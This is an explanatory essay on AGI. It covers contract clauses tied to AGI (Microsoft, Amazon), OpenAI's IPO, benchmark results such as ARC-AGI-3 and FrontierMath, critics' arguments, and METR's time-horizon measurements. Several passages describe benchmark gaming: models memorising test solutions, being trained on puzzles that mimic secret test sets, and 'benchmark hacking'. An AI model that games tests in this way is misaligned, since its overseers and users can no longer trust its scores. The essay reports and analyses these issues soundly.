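### Why the companies tied rights to AGI

A clause like this lets two parties make a deal even if they disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive during the contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2019 the rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI would have been worth $50 billion if AGI arrived during the contract, and that Microsoft put the chance of that at 5 per cent and OpenAI at 40 per cent. By its own estimate, Microsoft would give up 0.05 × $50 billion, or $2.5 billion, while OpenAI would keep rights it valued at $20 billion. If OpenAI in return offered Microsoft better terms on everything before AGI, worth $10 billion, both companies would think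 they had gained. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary from early 2026, calls the clause "probably an easy concession" for that time.

OpenAI also had a reason that went beyond price: it could hardly pursue its mission if it had already sold AGI to one company.

The trade becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. If Microsoft raises its estimate of the probability of AGI from 5 to 30 per cent, it will value the rights it gave up for $2.5 billion at $15 billion, and it will have good reason to reopen the contract. The two sides also have to think seriously about what would count as AGI, which they could put off while AGI seemed remote.

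The chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about what would count as AGI. Late in 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed, according to Reuters. Earlier that year Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed measuring success by whether the world economy was growing by 10 per cent. Altman was talking about what the technology could do and Nadella about its effect on the economy, so by Nadella's standard the clause might not have taken effect before the contract ended.

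### What an early declaration was worth

The companies had a large financial incentive to disagree. Reuters puts OpenAI's revenue share at about 20 per cent, and Quartz reported that a source gave CNBC the same figure in April 2026. Neither company included the percentage in its announcements. At that share, verification a year earlier would save OpenAI roughly $4 billion on yearly revenue of $20 billion, or $4.8 billion at the $2 billion a month that OpenAI reported in March 2026. At the higher rate, a panel that took three extra months to decide would have cost OpenAI more than $1 billion.

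This calculation is a simplification. The October agreement spread payments over a longer period, so some of the money might have changed hands later anyway. Microsoft also owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so if OpenAI kept an extra $4 billion, Microsoft's stake would gain about $1.1 billion in value, reducing its net loss to about $2.9 billion. A large sum would still depend on a word the two companies used differently.

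Since April 2026, the same calculation has given zero, because OpenAI pays through 2030 or until it reaches the cap, whether or not anyone thinks it has built AGI. OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era" that September, but the published payment terms did not depend on whether he was right.

OpenAI also had reasons not to declare AGI. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and supplied much of its computing power, and a declaration would have caused a dispute with the partner OpenAI relied on most. Under the 2019 arrangement, this raised the worry that OpenAI might build AGI without declaring it, letting Microsoft keep selling technology that OpenAI had promised to reserve for its mission.

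Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, claimed in court in 2024 that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it. The claim required a very permissive definition of AGI, such as the Emerging level of Morris and colleagues. GPT-4 would probably not have met a $100 billion profit test.

The courts never decided whether Musk was right about GPT-4. When the dispute reached a jury in 2026, it was mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of manipulating him into giving $38 million and then attaching a for-profit business to the nonprofit, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He wanted $150 billion in damages redirected to a charitable trust and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach, according to Fortune's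 *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot". The court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the case was decided on the date of the lawsuit, OpenAI's victory is not evidence that GPT-4 fell short of AGI.

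### Hurricanes and drug approvals

Other industries also make payments depend on uncertain events, and they have learned to choose events that are easy to check. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which insurers sell to investors. The investors receive interest and get their money back if no disaster happens. If a hurricane of the kind described in the bond strikes, the insurer keeps some or all of the money to pay claims. Some early bonds described the disaster vaguely, and after a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) and its bondholders spent five years in court over what the bond covered. Many newer bonds use a simpler trigger, such as the wind speed at a particular place.

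A simple trigger can miss the event that the parties care about. If a bond pays the insurer when wind reaches 120 miles an hour, and the weather station records 117 in a storm that destroys the town, the insurer gets nothing. Insurers accept that risk because strong wind and heavy damage usually go together and because anyone can read the instrument.

AGI has no measuring instrument like those used for hurricanes. A contract could use a score on a fixed benchmark, but the developer could train its model just for that benchmark. It could instead use audited profits of $100 billion, which would be much easier to check than the "ability" to generate them. Such profits would show that investors could be paid, but a company could earn that much without AGI or lose money after building it. For hurricanes, the easy measurement is a fairly good substitute for the thing itself. People disagree about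 what AGI is, so they can't agree on how good a substitute any measurement would be.

When a large drug company buys a small one with an experimental drug, the two often disagree about whether the drug will work, so the buyer promises an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it by a certain date. As in the October 2025 arrangement, experts judge whether something has met a standard. But the FDA exists independently of the contract and reviews many drugs, and the buyer and seller neither write its rules nor pick its reviewers. The deadline also means that a drug can clearly fail. An AGI panel would have been making its first decision, under a private definition, with billions of dollars at stake for the two companies that set it up.

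A public body that certified AGI for everyone would solve some of these problems. It would still have to choose a definition, and the companies would have a reason to lobby it over that choice.

### Amazon's $35 billion

On February 25, 2026, while the Microsoft clause was still in force, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported for The Information, in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first. Another $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or holding an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock market. They cited three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI executives, and the parties were still negotiating. Sharma noted in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

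The companies signed two days later. OpenAI (2026) announced that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Amazon attached the investment agreement to its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the agreement, Amazon could buy some or all of the remaining shares at any time. It had to buy all of them if OpenAI went ahead with an IPO, or within five business days of learning that a "Mandatory Funding Event" had occurred. The commitment would end on December 31, 2028 at the latest. Amazon blacked out the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event, saying that the information was not material and was of a kind that it keeps confidential.

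The event may have been AGI, as The Information's sources suggested before the signing, but the signed text does not confirm or rule that out. It could equally have been a revenue target, or the parties could have replaced AGI with something else in the last two days of negotiation. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites a second outlet, the Financial Times, for the claim that the milestone was AGI. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, spoke only of "certain milestones".

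Altman seemed to deny it. On the day of the signing, an interviewer for CNBC (2026) asked him whether any of the new transactions had "AGI term limits" like Microsoft's. He replied that because AGI now seemed near, "we're not doing new deals that, like, you know, stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a signal that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But the question and his answer were about agreements that end when AGI is reached, whereas a funding trigger would require Amazon to pay at that point. Altman may have meant to rule out both, but he explicitly ruled out only agreements that end with AGI.

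If the event was AGI, the trigger would have differed from Microsoft's because Amazon would get shares for its money, at the same price of about $688 each that it paid for the first batch. If the world believed that OpenAI had built AGI and the shares rose to $1,000, Amazon would want to buy at $688 even without an obligation. The obligation would matter only if the shares were worth less than $688. For example, if OpenAI announced AGI but investors were unimpressed and the shares fell to $400, Amazon would have to pay $35 billion for shares worth about $20 billion. It would then have a strong reason to argue that OpenAI had not built AGI, and under the agreement a Delaware judge would decide the dispute without a jury.

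Amazon paid much sooner than it had to. In its April 30 quarterly report, quoted by Calcbench, Amazon said it had invested $15 billion and described both triggers as still in the future. By its next report, on July 31, it had invested the full $50 billion. It invested another $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Amazon gave no reason for investing early, and OpenAI had not gone public.

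Amazon's purchase of only some of the remaining shares in the second quarter was probably voluntary, because under the agreement a Mandatory Funding Event would normally have forced it to buy them all at once. This isn't certain, because the agreement allowed a partial purchase if the law did not yet permit a full one, and Amazon blacked out some of the text on forced purchases. The final purchase, for $21.3 billion, is harder to interpret because it covered all the shares that were left, as either a voluntary or a forced purchase would have. OpenAI had confidentially filed papers for an IPO with the SEC in June, but that alone did not oblige Amazon to buy.

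Amazon's payment is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI reached AGI, or even that the two companies agreed it had. The secrecy is still a problem, because if the redacted event was AGI and OpenAI notified Amazon that it had happened, the companies could have acted on a declaration of AGI without anyone else knowing about it.

### Selling shares to the public

An AGI clause would have complicated an IPO. Before April 2026, anyone valuing OpenAI's shares had to guess whether a panel would verify AGI and, if so, in which year OpenAI would stop paying a fifth of its revenue to Microsoft. Reuters pointed out that this would make a big difference to the finances of a company preparing to sell stock. OpenAI cited "greater predictability" as one benefit of the April amendment. It did not mention an IPO, but six weeks later it announced that it had filed for one.

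Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI announced a confidential IPO filing on June 8, a week after Anthropic announced its own. A confidential filing lets the SEC review a company's disclosures before investors can see them, so the announcements did not show whether either company defines AGI in its filing, warns investors about it or still has any agreement that depends on it.

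That wording will matter, because US law lets investors sue over misleading statements in the documents used to sell them shares. A company that claimed in its prospectus to have reached AGI would need a definition it could defend, whereas a chief executive talking on a podcast would not. Press coverage can't supply that definition, because outlets describe AGI differently. The Los Angeles Times reported that the companies wanted the money to build a system "smarter than humans at all cognitive work", while PYMNTS described AGI as AI that functions at the same level as humans. An investor relying on the first description would expect a much more capable system than an investor relying on the second.

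On the day it announced its IPO filing, OpenAI published a plan for its future that is not part of the IPO papers. Raymond (2026), in *OpenAIが上場準備へ「すべての人にAGIを」*, reports that one of the plan's goals is to provide a "personal AGI" to everyone on Earth. In 2019 OpenAI had treated AGI as the point at which its main commercial partner would have to stop selling OpenAI's technology. In 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it was presenting AGI as something it would supply to customers.

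## Benchmark results and the abilities they may miss

Much of the public case that AGI is close rests on large jumps in benchmark scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best model had scored about 5 per cent in July 2025. It also reported 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, where the best score in March 2026 had been 0.5 per cent.

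### What a high score can show

A benchmark score directly supports conclusions only about tasks of the same kind. A person's performance usually supports broader conclusions, because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who solves research problems in number theory can almost certainly follow a recipe and remember a colleague's name. An AI system is more likely than a person to have one of these abilities without the others.

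Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and the harder ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 turns the grids into games. *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists the model Inkling 2 Small with 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The model's skill at the puzzles hardly carried over to the games, although the same people designed both for the same purpose.

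Very small systems can also do fairly well, though nobody would expect them to do an accountant's job. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020.

A high score is therefore good evidence that a machine can do the tasks in the test, but much weaker evidence that it can do the other things a person with the same score could do.

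### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, only 25 of them public. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and either presses a key or clicks on a cell. Players are not told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would be little help. The first level is easy and teaches the basic moves, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Most games take a person a few minutes.

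The score rewards solving each level in few actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the level score is min(1.15, h/a)², so a model that needs twice as many actions as people scores a quarter on that level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game a model that finished only the first level, as efficiently as people do, would score 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. The models of March 2026 scored lower still, at 0.5 per cent or less.

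A score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 is well above what an ordinary person gets, even though ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level comes only from the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't lower it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the benchmark's rules make the estimate plausible.

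| Tested | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

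All these scores are for the semi-private games, which ARC Prize shows to a model only through the developer's servers. The standard scores in the last three rows come from Faisal's news report. Fable 5.2's 97.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's list and is almost certainly an adapter score, because the model's standard score is lower.

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness keeps Astra's notes and moves from each turn but discards its private reasoning. If Astra works out that pushing two blocks together opens a gate and doesn't write that down, it has to work it out again on the next turn. As OpenAI described this harness in July, it also drops the oldest messages once the record passes 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a grid takes up 4,096 characters, so the record can hold at most about 42 grids. By the end of a 200-move game,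 the harness will have dropped most of the game from the record.

The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's tools for managing a long conversation. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the record grows too long, it replaces older parts with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, work the same way. Both harnesses use the same model, and neither includes an explanation of the games.

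ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. In the adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every level. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than in its best standard run. That setting should leave little private reasoning to keep, so the summaries of earlier play may account for most of the gain, but ARC Prize did not test the summaries and the retained reasoning separately.

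But TNW's headline goes too far. OpenAI had already tried the same two features on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the 25 public games, which are easier. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. If the harness alone explained Astra's result, Sol should have come much closer to 100. TNW's criticism does hold for the comparison that spread most widely at Astra's launch, 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8 about two months earlier.

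The standard score is better for comparing models, because every developer's model runs under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. To do so, it would have to know what it will need later and write it down.

The adapter score is more informative about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The human players remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so the comparison is less fair if the harness erases Astra's. OpenAI also built the adapter's features for long conversations in general, and customers get them. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It called Astra's result a major milestone but added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

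Astra also cost far more than the people it beat. The adapter run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

A harness written specially for these games can do much more than the adapter. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and plan their moves inside it. They report 95.35 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the games where it scored 13.3 per cent in the standard harness. Nobody has verified that figure, and they reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. ARC Prize doesn't treat scores on public games as evidence of progress towards AGI, because designers can study those games. In ARC Prize's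 own trials, a harness that researchers had built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

Models may be taking over some of that human design work. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote its own programs for each game to read the board, search and plan. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the most general ideas from external harnesses would be built into the developers' products, as had already happened with step-by-step reasoning.

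### Research mathematics and expert questions

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains problems that mathematicians wrote to be as hard as short research projects, each with an answer that a computer can check. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, launched it with 50 problems in July 2025 and published a corrected version with 43 in June 2026. Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems (97.6 per cent) and later solved the last one, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the set saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

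No ordinary human baseline exists for Tier 4. In 2025 Epoch AI held a contest on other FrontierMath problems. Teams of four or five mathematically trained people solved 19 per cent on average in four and a half hours. Specialists with weeks to work would do better. Astra is clearly stronger than almost anyone at this kind of problem, but its answers alone don't show whether it would choose a worthwhile problem or notice that a colleague's conjecture was badly posed.

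Humanity's Last Exam is broader. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released it in January 2025. Its roughly 2,500 questions range from classics to organic chemistry and have short answers that a computer can mark. Specialists wrote questions in their own fields, so no one person could be expected to do well on the whole exam. The best models at launch scored under 10 per cent, and Google reported 37.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, without tools, in November 2025. Several generations of models have come out since then. The paper introducing the exam says that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions but would not by itself indicate AGI.

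Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models of the time failed it, so those models were bound to score low. Some of the later rise in scores would have happened with any new model that had different weaknesses, even if it was no more capable overall.

### The case for near dates

Each ARC-AGI test has lasted less time than the one before. The first lasted about five years. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent on it, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if the adapter score counts. These tests are useful evidence because their designers were trying to find what AI lacked. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) said that its games would demand "new AI capabilities", including exploration, planning, memory and working out a goal. General-purpose models then acquired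 enough of these capabilities to beat the games, while also improving at mathematics and computer use.

How far this should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within five years (the numbers here are invented). She thinks a result like Astra's had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if AGI is that close and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. Her new probability is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 27 per cent. A second forecaster shared her 20 and 90 per cent estimates, but he was sure that the games needed something current methods lack, so he gave the result only a 10 per cent chance if AGI was far off. His probability should rise more, to about 69 per cent, because he was more confident that current methods would fail.

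How quickly AI systems saturate a benchmark doesn't show how many more benchmarks will follow. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether a system can invent new ideas. Even if systems saturate every new test within months, AGI has not arrived while designers can still devise another that people find easy and the systems fail. AGI becomes more likely as such tests become harder to devise.

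### Faulty tasks, familiar tasks and easy marking

Many benchmark tasks are flawed. Epoch AI has addressed errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for biology, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming, consists of 500 tasks in which models must fix real faults in published software. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of these tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

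Errors like these usually make models look worse than they are. In SWE-bench Verified they affect at least 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that fixed every fault properly might still score only about 84 per cent. A score well above that would be suspicious, because the model could have got the extra marks by remembering the particular solution that the tests accept. In its audit, OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

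*ARC-AGI-3* describes how training can spoil a test even when the test stays secret and the model cannot memorise the answers. A developer asks a model to invent thousands of puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them, keeps the solutions that a program confirms, and trains the model on the reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few of the secret ones will be really new to the model. ARC Prize believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code of the ARC puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned that code.

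For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation therefore made the secret games different from the public ones. Some evidence suggests that models have trained on similar games anyway. The Decoder reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Claude Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in an unusual way, it scored lower than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Ning's test can't show what Anthropic used for training, and two games are too few to decide between the two explanations.

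Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and recommend tests that change every month or that a program generates at the moment of testing. New questions would deal with memorisation, but benchmarks would still favour tasks with answers that a computer can mark. Developers also find it easiest to train models on these tasks, because they can use the marks to show the model which attempts to imitate. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models can automate a field when their training covers it well and exact feedback is available. If so, benchmarks mostly test the kinds of work these models do best. For example, a benchmark can easily test whether a model can add up an accountant's ledger, but it is harder to mark the accountant's decision about whether to believe a client who says the receipts burned in a fire.

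### Learning that lasts

Several well-known sceptics of near dates say that the benchmarks leave out abilities a system needs to be general. In his 2025 essay "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A new employee may be of little use in her first month, but she becomes valuable because she learns from her mistakes and gets to know the firm. A language model, he argued, starts each session with the abilities it had at the end of training, so its hundredth day on the job is much like its first. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agreed in an interview with Patel that October.

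One could test this by giving a model and a capable new employee the same job for six months, with the same corrections from the same manager. If Patel is right, the employee's error rate will keep falling, while the model's will level off early, at a higher rate, however many notes it keeps.

Developers usually reply that long context windows and stored notes can make up for the missing ability. Patel anticipated this reply and doubted that written notes could teach a skill, because a musician who read excellent notes by a hundred failed beginners would still have to practise. ARC-AGI-3 now gives some evidence for the developers' view. Astra invented a compact notation to record where objects were, what the controls did and which steps remained, and it used these notes over hundreds of turns. In ARC Prize's other experiment, it wrote programs that stored skills rather than facts. It could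 run the patrol predictor again, for example, without having to work out how patrols move. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and her co-authors, who won ARC Prize's 2026 paper award, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code.

These results show that the claim that models can't learn during a task is out of date. They don't show that a model could learn what the six-month trial requires, because an ARC-AGI-3 game takes people minutes and the model doesn't keep what it learned after the game ends. On a longer job, a notes file would probably help a model keep track of a client's payment habits. It would help less with learning an editor's sense of when a paragraph is too long, because she may be unable to put that into words.

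Training on records from deployment could fill that gap. A developer with millions of users could collect their corrections and train the next model on them. Every copy would then have learned from every user's job, which no human profession can do. But the learning would come in steps, months apart, and many firms would not allow their records to be used. A model that learned from all law firms would still lack the private customs of each one, unless the developer trained a separate version for every client.

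### Learning from little experience

People often need only a few attempts to learn something new, and many researchers have doubted that language models could match this. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra, run in the adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they eventually solved. It now finds that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

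Part of the earlier human advantage may have come from eyesight. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. In the text versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that scored 0.4 per cent on the original test. The text versions could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, and five games are a small sample. Still, the result suggests that not every failure on ARC-AGI-3 is a failure to learn.

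Counting actions also leaves out training before the game and thinking between moves. Astra may have trained on more puzzle games than any person could play in a lifetime, and it can think as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. People also come prepared, by evolution and childhood. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, found that they explored without a definite hypothesis more often than models did. It suggests that future benchmarks break the expectations players bring with them. This should lower the score of a model that has learned the habits of puzzle games more than that of a model that has learned how to learn.

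### The physical world

Yann LeCun has argued for years that a system trained mainly on text can't understand how the physical world behaves. He wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data, building an internal "world model" that predicts what will happen next. In 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. GPT-4 answered questions of this kind correctly the next year. LeCun could fairly reply that describing a push is easier than making one. He also points out that no AI can clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can do without special training.

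Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes something close to a test of that example. In November 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis put nine language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, and separate software kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for themselves before facing rooms with new layouts and lighting. All nine got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

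LeCun's dishwasher example therefore still holds, but the models are improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71.0 out of 100 on these tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier, averaged 46.1. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, and that its immediate predecessor scored 27.6 per cent. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that the improvement extends to robotics tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model.

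Some of the failures may also be due to the robot's controls. The robot had most trouble with grasping, and a model can identify exactly where a plate should go and still have no good way to close the fingers around it. In an experiment with real robotic arms that Laurente-Ticong also describes, better control software, with no change to the model, raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five attempts in ten to ten in ten and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4. A fair test of LeCun's claim would have a person operate the same slow, clumsy robot by remote control. If the person could load the dishwasher and the model still could not, the failure would be due to the model.

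None of this matters for definitions of AGI that exclude physical work, unless LeCun is right that poor physical understanding also weakens reasoning in other areas. Astra's results in mathematics and the grid games count against that stronger claim.

### Reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, focuses mainly on errors, arguing that language models will keep making things up and failing unpredictably at simple tasks, however impressive their best work becomes. His 2022 essay Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall has proved a poor forecast of what models could do, since nearly every score in this section came later. He responds that much of the progress came from combining neural networks with code and explicit rules, as he had recommended. The programs Astra used in its games fit that description, although Astra wrote them itself.

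His claim about reliability is harder to dismiss, and ordinary benchmark scores are a poor test of it. Small error rates compound over a long job such as closing the monthly books. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time on each step will finish 37 per cent of 100-step jobs without error, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish 90 per cent. Yet the two models would usually get the same score on a set of 43 problems. Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving programme, calls closing this gap a "march of nines", in which each extra nine takes about as much effort as the one before.

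A proper test of Marcus's claim would repeat the same ordinary jobs hundreds of times, with small changes, and measure the rate of serious errors. He would be wrong if each new generation of models cut that rate by a similar proportion until it fell below the human rate. The robot trials give early evidence from very simple jobs. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the nine models, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. In a separate trial the testers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine, Astra included, broke it at least once.

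## Trends in task length and in computing resources

Models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, so scores on any one of them can't show a trend for long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can finish. This measure, which METR calls the model's time horizon, has no upper limit. It has grown from seconds in 2019 to many hours in 2026, and a common argument for near dates extends that growth to tasks that take people a month. Another argument depends on how long the computing power, money and research behind each new model can keep growing.

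### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically marked tasks, nearly all from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from a list of four file names. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and to write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

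METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, t is two hours. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

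p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β for each model, plots the logarithm of h against the model's release date, and fits a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

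A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks of that length, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

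Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate. On the original tasks its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes. Since σ(x) is 0.8 when x is ln 4, the slope is

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

With this slope, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.585), or two-thirds. Because the odds fall so gradually, a user who wants much higher reliability has to choose much shorter tasks. The horizon is under 7 minutes for 90 per cent success and 289/99^(1/0.585) minutes, or about 7 seconds, for 99 per cent.

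The 7-second figure is an extrapolation far beyond what METR measured. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could change the result. If 2 per cent were broken, even a perfect model could not reach 99 per cent.

The result also depends on the shape of the curve. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, which would give p = 2^(−t/h). That formula puts Opus 4.5's 99 per cent horizon at about 4 minutes, but it also puts the 80 per cent horizon at 93 minutes, whereas METR's figure was 27. METR's own curve implausibly implies that Opus 4.5 would complete 11 per cent of tasks that take a person a month, so neither curve is reliable far from the measurements.

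### From three minutes to sixteen hours

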